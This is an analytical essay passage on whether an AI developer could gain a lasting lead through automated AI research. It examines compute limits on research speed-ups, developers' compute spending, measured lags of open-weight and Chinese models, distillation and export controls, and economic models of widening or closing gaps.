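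He then lists ways capable agents could get more out of the same chips. They could run smaller experiments and learn to predict from them how a large model will behave. They could also come up with better ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. Some improvements, such as better code around an existing model, need few large experiments, and a developer can concentrate on whichever approach compute limits least.

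Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible and one below 30 times is doubtful. As evidence that better researchers matter a great deal, he cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, which is already above the ceiling of 5.7. Either that ceiling is too low or the researchers overestimate the effect of talent, and the survey is too small to determine which.

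His most important reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and experiments come to need less compute as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the production function double, so output doubles and the ceiling rises too. If this always held, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would return to r = 1, however poorly labour replaced compute.

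This reply could fail under Whitfill and Wu's second specification. Developers tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models, so their largest training runs take as many chips as before, and they can't run more experiments near that scale. A developer could avoid this by keeping its largest model at the same level of ability for a while and training it with fewer and fewer chips. Meanwhile, it would learn less about larger models, and some ideas might work only in those.

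Davidson answers that large experiments cannot be as essential as this suggests. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, under which fewer large experiments would have slowed progress no matter how many researchers there were. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because the research workforce was growing quickly and may have compensated for the lost experiments.

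He concludes that ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute barely slows progress at first but could slow it more once labour has grown by several factors of ten. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This is a tentative personal estimate from a rough research note, and it implies that the most extreme version of the feedback loop is more likely than not to fail.

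### Are compute and labour in balance today?

The equal weights in the example assume that, at present, 1% more compute would help research as much as 1% more labour. The ceiling depends on this assumption as well as on ρ. With ρ = −0.4, the ceiling equals the weight on compute raised to the power −2.5.

| Evidence on the balance today | Weight on compute | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
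| Equal weights | 0.5 | 5.7 times |
| Greenblatt's rule | 0.45 | 7.4 times |
| A critic's guess about Anthropic | 0.29 | 22 times |

The first row uses Cunningham and colleagues' argument that a company that spends efficiently gives each input a share of the budget equal to its weight. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and the table treats the rest as compute. The last row comes from a critic of Whitfill and Wu's method, who guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. If those guesses were right, Anthropic should have been spending more on researchers than on chips, but the critic pointed out that it was doing the reverse.

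One possible explanation is that a fast-growing company cannot hire and train good researchers as quickly as it can rent chips. It then has more compute than its staff can use well, and agents that supply the missing labour would speed up research a lot before the company ran short of chips. If a company is already short of chips, even the first improvements in its agents do little to speed up its research. Two developers with equally good agents could therefore gain quite different amounts from improving them.

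Better agents may also lead companies to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to do so when its researchers become more productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, a company that doubles its compute can double its pace by making its researchers twice as productive, rather than 3.5 times.

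Tadepalli concludes that AI's contribution explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, whereas METR tentatively put it at 80%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but compute for experiments can grow faster than compute for training. The size of Tadepalli's correction depends on how much of the growth in experiment compute was unusual, since Anthropic was already adding chips quickly before the acceleration began. Better agents may also have led Anthropic to buy more chips, which would make the two causes hard to separate. Still, a rival that copied Anthropic's agents without its chips would reproduce only part of the speed-up.

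### How developers divide their computing power

Large training runs get most of the public attention but use a small part of the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Developer and period | Spending on compute for research and development | Share for the final training of released models |
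|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, basic research, training data generation, and models the companies never released. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' size and typical chip prices. The figures also measure spending rather than calculations, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

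At OpenAI, research and experiments cost about nine times as much as final training runs in 2024, whereas Whitfill and Wu had used a ratio of one to three. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since a company can count a large experiment as training. The newer figures also suggest that a developer would gain little by skipping final runs. If OpenAI had cancelled all of them in 2024, it could have increased the rest of its research compute by only about a tenth.

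Taking chips away from customers would free up more compute for research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Moving all of the second amount to research would have raised its research compute by about two thirds, but cost it nearly all of its revenue. In the production-function example, that increase in compute lifts a developer with a thousand times today's labour from 4.9 to 7.8 times today's pace.

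Amazon, Google and Microsoft use some of that capacity to run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developers may have no power to reassign those chips to research.

Total spending has since grown rapidly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion for 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much goes to experiments.

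It is also unclear how much compute goes to running research agents. Coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute has risen 100-fold, but that figure doesn't show whether the share is now 2% or 50%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how well labour replaces compute by giving research teams random amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

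### What a compute limit does to the race

When a shortage of chips holds research back, further improvements in agents speed it up less. In the example with ρ = −0.4, a developer that raises its research labour from 10 to 100 times today's level speeds up by 60%. The next tenfold increase adds 24%, and the one after that about 10%. A developer that stops at 100 times today's labour while its rival goes on to 1,000 needs only 28% more compute to match the rival's pace. If it stops at 10 times while the rival goes on to 100, it needs about twice as much compute. Settling for "good enough" is therefore safer for a developer whose agents are already strong.

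This undercuts the claim in premise 5 that the strength of a developer's agents determines its pace, whatever chips it has. But it does little for developers that are short of both strong agents and chips. Z.ai's research compute was about a twenty-third of OpenAI's. Under the same production function, with OpenAI's position set to 1, unlimited research labour would bring Z.ai to only about a quarter of OpenAI's pace. Z.ai can still copy what others have discovered, but better agents alone cannot make up for the experiments it lacks the compute to run.

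The largest American developers differ less. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 comes to nearly $40 billion a year, and OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion. Near the ceiling, that gap of about a quarter would almost offset a tenfold difference in research labour, but it would offset very little if Davidson is right that ρ is close to zero.

A lead in chips is easier to measure than a lead in agents. Rivals can't copy it by hiring someone or reading a paper, but they can buy or rent chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so others had most of the supply. SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Whether an advantage in chips lasts depends on who can keep paying for them, on export rules, and on whether early profits let the leader outbid everyone else.

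Better software can also offset a rival's lead in chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer with a third of its rival's chips could match the rival's effective compute by being a year ahead in algorithms. That holds only if the gains apply to experiments as much as to finished models and the developer can keep them secret for the whole year.

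## How quickly do rivals catch up with the leader?

A leader rarely keeps an advance to itself for a whole year. In the first five months of 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download were about as capable as the best closed models from four months earlier. It is therefore far from obvious that rivals copy a leader's advances too slowly to stop its lead from growing, as premise 4 claims.

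What a rival copies from the leader matters as much as how soon. It may copy a finished skill, such as writing good code, or it may copy research ability, meaning the methods, know-how and research agents it needs to make the next advance itself. A rival that copies only finished skills has to wait for the leader's next model before it can copy again.

### What each channel passes on

Rivals can gain research ability from published papers because papers explain methods, and even a partial description can be enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1. DeepSeek trained its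 model, R1, with perhaps a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

But leaders can use published methods too. If a new method saves every developer the same share of its computing power, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips still has only a tenth of the leader's effective computing power. Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new model's design on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep working in the meantime.

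Staff who change employers take research ability with them, including knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. Staff can move to or from the leaders, but salaries favour the leaders. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore probably do more to keep American companies level with each other than to help Chinese companies catch up.

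The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and modify it. Rivals get all of the model's finished skills, and some research ability because they can use it as a research agent. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) rated it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Such programs let researchers run experiments faster. But the weights don't reveal the training data or the failed experiments behind a model. Since the companies with the strongest models mostly keep them closed, open-weight releases mainly spread what followers have already achieved.

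A rival can also pay to use the leader's released agents in its own research. This doesn't teach the rival how to build such agents, and the leader can cut off its access.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, mostly passes on finished skills. It needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. How well a skill transfers depends on the skill and on the size of the smaller model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 84% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97%, and 34% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%.

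Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A follower still has to run its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of problems.

A several-fold saving in computing power can still shorten the leader's time lead a lot. Suppose a follower has equally good algorithms but a tenth of the leader's computing power, and that new algorithms and extra chips each triple what it can do every year. At that combined ninefold yearly gain, it needs a little over a year to reach the leader's present level. If distillation cuts the computing power needed to a quarter, the follower gets there in five months. These growth rates are round numbers, but the two results are close to the ends of the range that researchers have measured.

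Theft can give a rival anything the leader has, including the methods in its code and, if the weights are stolen, a working model. Of these channels, only theft could let a rival obtain a research agent that the leader has never released. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

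### Measured lags

The four-month figure for open-weight models comes from Epoch AI, which compared models on its capabilities index for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. Epoch counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

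This is a lenient test. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The gap in points suggests a lag of about seven months, because open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average and Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Other groups compare a follower with the leaders' earlier models but use different tests. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measures models' hacking skill. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combined benchmarks from several fields to assess DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and separates the public ones from those whose questions are secret. For Europe, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviews research published up to November 2025.

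| Who trails whom | Measured on | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, June 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models* |
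| Open-weight behind closed | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Chinese behind American, average since 2023 | Many benchmarks | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier, April 2026 | Several fields | 8 | CAISI |
| European behind the frontier, late 2025 | Literature review | 6 to 12 | Negele and colleagues |

Followers look better on public benchmarks than on private ones, plausibly because their developers tune models to the public tests. They also look better on short tasks than on long ones. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from a single open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It matched a four-month-old Claude model on narrow tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on long exercises in simulated networks. AI research consists largely of long tasks with no published answers, so the longer lags are probably a better guide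 to how far followers' research agents trail the leader's.

How far Kimi K3 trails the leading models depends heavily on the test. The day after it was announced, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest American models in a test of front-end coding, the writing of the parts of a website that users see. scaling01 then used two broader measures, and estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index weighted towards agents and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. In research-level mathematics it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

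A rival can also be only a few months behind the leader and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the same agent-heavy index, matching a model OpenAI had released only 3.4 months earlier. In those months the leaders had gained nine points, with the best closed model, Fable 5, reaching 60.

It is unclear whether lags are shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models need half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of agents. However, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it, which is more than half of 8.5. Open models also began the reasoning era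 12 points behind, compared with 36 at the start of the previous era, so they had a smaller gap to close.

AISI's results also suggest that followers are getting closer, because AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking. On Epoch's broader index, though, the average lag of open-weight models was three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026. None of these series shows the steadily growing time lead that would support premise 4, but most of the data come from before research agents did much of the research.

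### A near tie at the top

Among the leading American companies, the order changes with almost every release. One online analysis compared each company's best model with the trend line for the whole frontier. OpenAI went from 5.7 months behind the trend in September 2024 to 1.6 months ahead of it three months later. Google DeepMind went from 7.2 months behind to slightly ahead within May 2024. These jumps exaggerate how quickly a company's research catches up, because its public position changes only when it releases a model, while its research continues between releases.

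The same thing happened in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At a rate of 14 points a year, that put Anthropic about four months ahead. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's public lead lasted about a week.

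GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 tied on the index, but not on all kinds of work. Epoch AI also gave both models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two developers with equal benchmark scores may therefore have research agents of quite different value.

The public tie also doesn't show how the companies compare internally. Suppose two developers release models with equal scores on the same day. If one released its model as soon as training ended and the other tested its model for four months first, the second developer was four months ahead. Such delays are common. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. They estimate that Anthropic's Mythos may have finished training 114 days before the company released Fable 5, a related model, to the public.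 Companies may also hold back their best models for longer, or never sell them, for safety or competitive reasons.

For the research feedback loop, the date that matters is when a developer's own researchers start using a new agent. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from February 24, 2026. According to scaling01's projection, Chinese models will reach that level in March 2027, more than a year later, or around the end of 2026 if Moonshot or Z.ai keeps up its own faster trend. These forecasts are uncertain, but even the earlier date would mean a lag of ten months, twice the lag that scaling01's article measured for Kimi K3.

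Part of the difference arises because most published lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas the time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. The two are equal only if the follower keeps retracing the leader's path at the same speed. If research agents have recently sped up the leader but not the follower, the published lag will understate the time lead. Outsiders cannot check whether this has happened at Anthropic, because the company removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's assessment.

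### Building on the leader's latest model

Parker Whitfill, who worked on the studies of research compute and self-sustaining acceleration, has raised a different objection to the idea that a lead is permanent. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, then uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower could then buy access to GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9 without paying to develop the two models in between, and might even end up ahead.

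A follower that does its research with models bought from the leader overtakes only if the leader is slow to build the next one. Suppose each generation takes six months to build, and the leader starts selling a model four months after its own researchers begin using it. A follower with equal chips and skill starts and finishes each generation four months after the leader, and spends much less. If research agents later cut the time per generation to one month and the leader still waits four months before selling, the same four-month lag puts the follower four generations behind.

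The leader can make rivals wait longer. It can keep its best research agents for internal use and sell weaker or narrower ones, or limit how much work outsiders can buy. It can also forbid customers from using its agents to build competing models. OpenAI already hides the full written reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors can't train on it.

A ban would be hard to enforce, because help with AI research looks much like help with any other programming. Withholding the agents works better, but the developer loses revenue that would help pay for the chips its next generation needs. Withholding also works poorly while two developers are nearly level. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5.2, a follower could have used GPT-6.2 Astra instead. A leader far ahead of everyone could withhold its agents more effectively, so product access would help rivals least when they are furthest behind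 and it would matter most.

Whitfill's follower would also need the know-how and the chips to train GPT-9, and GPT-8 could help only with the know-how.

### What slows copying in late 2026

The US government now treats distillation as a threat. In April 2026 the White House accused China of industrial-scale campaigns to extract American AI capabilities. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.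 This information can help developers detect such campaigns, but the advisory does not itself cut off anyone's access.

Outside analysts doubt that distillation explains everything. They also point to Chinese developers' more efficient use of limited computing power, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the agencies' account, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer can distil only the skills that its questions bring out, so a copied model may be strong in coding and weak elsewhere. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and CAISI based the hacking score on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

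If distillation is as important as the agencies believe, blocking it should slow followers noticeably, and there are early signs of this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November as planned. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

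A second barrier is access to chips. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which let them use Nvidia processors without importing any. Since November 19, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for access to large amounts of such computing power. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

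The effect of a doubled release interval on Moonshot's lag depends on how much progress each release contains. If Moonshot still made a full year of progress per year but released models half as often, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so its average public lag would grow by three months. If each release contained only as much progress as before, Moonshot would progress at half its old pace, and every year it would fall another six months behind a leader it had previously kept up with. Premise 4 requires a lag that never stops growing, as in this second case.

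Both reports rely on unnamed people describing delays that had only just begun or might never happen. Followers also adapt. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says can match models three or four times its size because of a new design.

Chinese developers are also building their own research feedback loops. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, quotes Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model development, as saying her team could already see an "actionable path" to models that improve themselves. Barriers to copying would slow a developer with its own feedback loop but wouldn't stop it.

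Both measures are aimed at China, so Anthropic or OpenAI could keep a lasting lead over the other only through secrecy, computing power or better research.

### Three networks of developers

Diffusion helps followers, but it can also benefit the leader when other developers improve on its work. Burtsev models this effect in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. For a single developer, his reproduction number shows whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle. For several developers, he adds a number for each pair that measures how much an improvement at one raises the other's research productivity.

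When two developers share research, their improvements can grow from cycle to cycle even if they would fade at either developer alone. In an example with two identical developers, each improvement leads in the next cycle to another 0.6 times as large at the same developer and, if they share everything they can, to one 0.5 times as large at the other. Without sharing, an improvement of size 1 leads to one of 0.6, then one of 0.36. With full sharing, each developer gets 0.6 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's, so improvements are 1.1 times as large each cycle.

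Burtsev simulates three such networks. In the closed network, three laboratories share little. The leader has a reproduction number of exactly 1 and the others are below 1, so the leader pulls away as small differences add up over many cycles. In the open network, all three laboratories are below 1 but share much of what they learn, which speeds them all up and makes the network as a whole self-amplifying. The third network represents global competition between blocs that invest more but exchange advances slowly and unequally.

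| Network | Research effort | Time for an improvement to feed back | First developer gets halfway to the limit | First developer gets 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years |

The open network reaches both the halfway and 80% marks before the closed one, even though it has a fifth less research effort and slower feedback. The competing blocs reach halfway first, but the open network overtakes them before the 80% mark. In this model, a leader that keeps its advances secret protects its lead but gives up the improvements rivals would have made to its ideas and passed back.

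Burtsev chose all the parameters to illustrate different mechanisms, not to describe real companies or countries, and nobody has measured how much one developer's advances raise another's productivity. The networks differ in effort and delay as well as openness, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. The times are for whichever developer gets there first, so they don't show how far behind the others are.

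Real AI development mixes the two extremes. Anthropic and OpenAI guard their methods, as in the closed network, while Moonshot and Z.ai publish weights that anyone can build on, including the two leaders. A leader can therefore use its followers' published advances while withholding its own. The two-developer example omits this possibility because it assumes that both developers share equally.

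## Can a lead become too large to reverse?

So far, rivals have matched each leading AI model within months. A lead could still become permanent if the leader improved faster than rivals could copy it, or if rivals decided catching up was no longer worth the cost. Economists have modelled both possibilities.

### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the economist Tobias Sytsma (RAND, February 2026), contains the most detailed model of a leader widening its lead. Sytsma compares two groups of countries, a leader and a follower, over 20 years. He assumes that AI can do any work a person can do, and tracks the gaps between the groups in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely they use it), computing hardware and income.

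The technology gap changes each year according to this equation:

change in technology gap = head start + feedback × technology gap + learning × deployment gap

In symbols, dG/dt = s + fG + bD. The head start s lasts three months to two years, then fades. The learning term bD reflects the data and experience a country gains by using AI, which is limited by how much AI the hardware can run. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.7 means the leader is about twice as good, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times as good.

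The feedback term f matters most. When f is negative, the follower closes part of the gap each year through imitation and its own research. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. When f is positive, better technology helps the leader improve faster, and at 0.5 the gap doubles every 1.4 years. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. A leader that is 1.65 times as good as the follower becomes 2.7 times as good after 1.4 years, 7.4 times after 2.8 years and 55 times after 4.2 years.

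This is much faster than ordinary compounding. If the follower stayed a fixed time behind, the leader's growth rate would have to double every 1.4 years to produce such a gap. Assuming a positive f therefore means assuming the faster-than-exponential growth that premise 3 requires.

### How a fourfold speed-up becomes 0.5

To set the highest value of f, Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. He supposes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of the extra progress improves technology in the broad sense, and that a quarter of the leader's advantage persists after diffusion:

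1.4 × (4 − 1) × ½ × ¼ ≈ 0.5

The figure of one half has some support, since one study attributes roughly 40% to 60% of improvements in leading AI systems to better algorithms. The figure of one quarter is only an assumption. If a tenth of the advantage persisted, the result would be about 0.2, and if half did, it would be about 1. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower did the same six months later, the difference in speed would last only six months.

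The result also doesn't fit the equation. In the equation, f multiplies the existing gap, so the leader gains faster as it gets further ahead. The calculation instead gives a steady difference in growth, with the leader's technology gaining about 68% a year on the follower's. The two yearly gains match only when the leader is 2.7 times as good as the follower. A positive f requires the speed-up to keep growing with the lead, but a fourfold speed-up supports only a steady difference.

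A steady difference of that size would still be serious, because it would produce a hundredfold technology gap in about nine years if the follower never automated its own research.

### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In some runs the gaps closed, and in others they kept growing even when the head start no longer contributed to them. He also counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio.

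He ran half of the simulations with investment that responds quickly to higher productivity and half with investment that responds slowly.

| Head start | Gaps close (fast / slow investment) | Income gap reaches a hundredfold (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

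In this model, no lead becomes permanent merely because it is large. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often gaps closed, because the feedback terms in the equations determine whether a gap grows. The head start determines only how large the gap is when the head start ends. With strong enough feedback, a 1% lead grows without limit, and with weak feedback even a tenfold lead fades.

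The remaining runs, about 28% of the total, diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap. In these runs, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, so a lead can keep growing and still be small for a long time.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive f. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years for the runs with a positive f and about 14.5 years for the others.

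He then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times as large. Under the strongest policy, the follower restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed the leader's research and hardware investment. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs with a negative f, but in only 12% of those with a positive f. Acting earlier raised the success rate with a positive f to about 25%. A milder policy, which kept the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, almost never worked when f was positive.

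The low success rate partly reflects how weak the policies were. The strongest one lowered f by only 0.06, while f could be as high as 0.5, so in most of these runs the technology gap still added to its own growth afterwards. The follower also had little time. On the logarithmic scale, a fivefold gap is 1.6 and a hundredfold gap is 4.6, so at f = 0.5 feedback alone would widen the gap from fivefold to a hundredfold in about two years. A policy strong enough to make f negative could still have reversed the lead.

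### A lead built on hardware

In the other 82 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, the technology gap did not reinforce itself. Nearly all of these leads grew through reinvestment instead. The leader earned more, spent part of the extra income on chips and data centres, used more AI, and learned from that use how to improve it. Better AI then raised the leader's income again.

When hardware limits deployment and investment responds quickly, the gaps grow if

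learning × reinvestment > technology feedback × (hardware feedback + reinvestment)

Both feedback terms are negative here because technology and hardware gaps shrink by themselves. Suppose technology feedback is −0.10, hardware feedback is −0.20 and reinvestment is 0.05. The right-hand side is then 0.015, so the gaps grow if learning is above 0.3. If learning is 0.5, they take about 20 years to double on the logarithmic scale. This slow growth may be why so few runs reached a hundredfold gap in this way.

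The reinvestment values in the simulations correspond to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national income a year on AI hardware. Cloud companies' infrastructure spending in 2025 was near the low end of that range, while the high end would resemble a wartime mobilisation. At 10%, a leader with 100 times the follower's income would spend ten times the follower's income on hardware each year.

Only two runs reached a hundredfold gap through deployment and learning, without reinvested income. In most cases the leader soon needed more hardware to keep expanding, and its growth then depended on reinvestment.

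Companies face a similar loop, in which more customers pay for more chips, so a developer could match the leader's research agents and still fall behind. But companies can also borrow or raise money from investors, so a developer's hardware depends less on its current income than a country's does in the model.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew f evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of that range is above zero, so most runs assumed a self-reinforcing technology gap from the start. The results therefore don't establish a 50% chance of a hundredfold gap.

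The range of values used for f nearly determines how many simulation runs reach a hundredfold gap. After a year with an average head start, the leader's technology is about 65% better than the follower's. If f is above roughly 0.12, feedback alone can turn that lead into a hundredfold gap by year 20, and just under half of the range is above 0.12. In the simulations with a one-year head start, 46% to 57% of runs reached a hundredfold income gap.

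If f was drawn uniformly, about 2,500 runs would have had a positive f and 1,500 a negative one. Around 78% of the runs with a positive f reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% of those with a negative f, more than half of which converged. Someone who thought f had only a 20% chance of being positive would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 20% of cases instead of 51%.

Sytsma chose wide ranges because nobody has measured most of these quantities, and he describes the results as patterns in the model, not forecasts. In the simulations, reinvestment can produce a large gap without a research feedback loop, but it usually takes longer and leaves the follower more chance to respond.

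The results also describe whole economies, so a hundredfold income gap between two groups of countries is weak evidence about whether Anthropic could build an irreversible lead over OpenAI. The model leaves out alliances, third countries and most of the ways companies in the same country influence each other.

Another limitation is that the strength of catch-up doesn't change as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap could become very large but would not grow forever. Copying works this way in Gan's model, so a larger lead takes more effort to keep. In the earlier example, the leader held a 30-point lead by gaining 5 points a month. It would have to gain 8 a month to hold a 60-point lead. If it gained less than the 2 points a month that the follower's own research adds, the follower would eventually overtake it.

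A leader that wants a permanent advantage must therefore keep moving fast or stop rivals from copying. Forethought similarly concludes that if growth kept accelerating for long enough, the leading country could produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to outgrow the others.

### When followers give up

A lead can become permanent without growing if the follower leaves the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows when an arbitrarily small head start is enough to make the follower drop out.

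In their first model, two companies compete for a patent, and one starts slightly earlier. Research costs each company the same amount per month, and a company's chance of making the discovery rises with the total time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to justify one company's research, but if both continue until one succeeds, both can expect to lose money.

If both continue, the leader is the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival. From then on it has no reason to quit, while the follower still expects a loss and has to leave. The follower can foresee this, so it leaves at the start and saves its money, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

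This result depends on three conditions: the prize can't support two competitors, each company can see what the other is doing, and the follower can never overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues show that followers may keep competing if they have a chance to overtake the leader and become the favourite.

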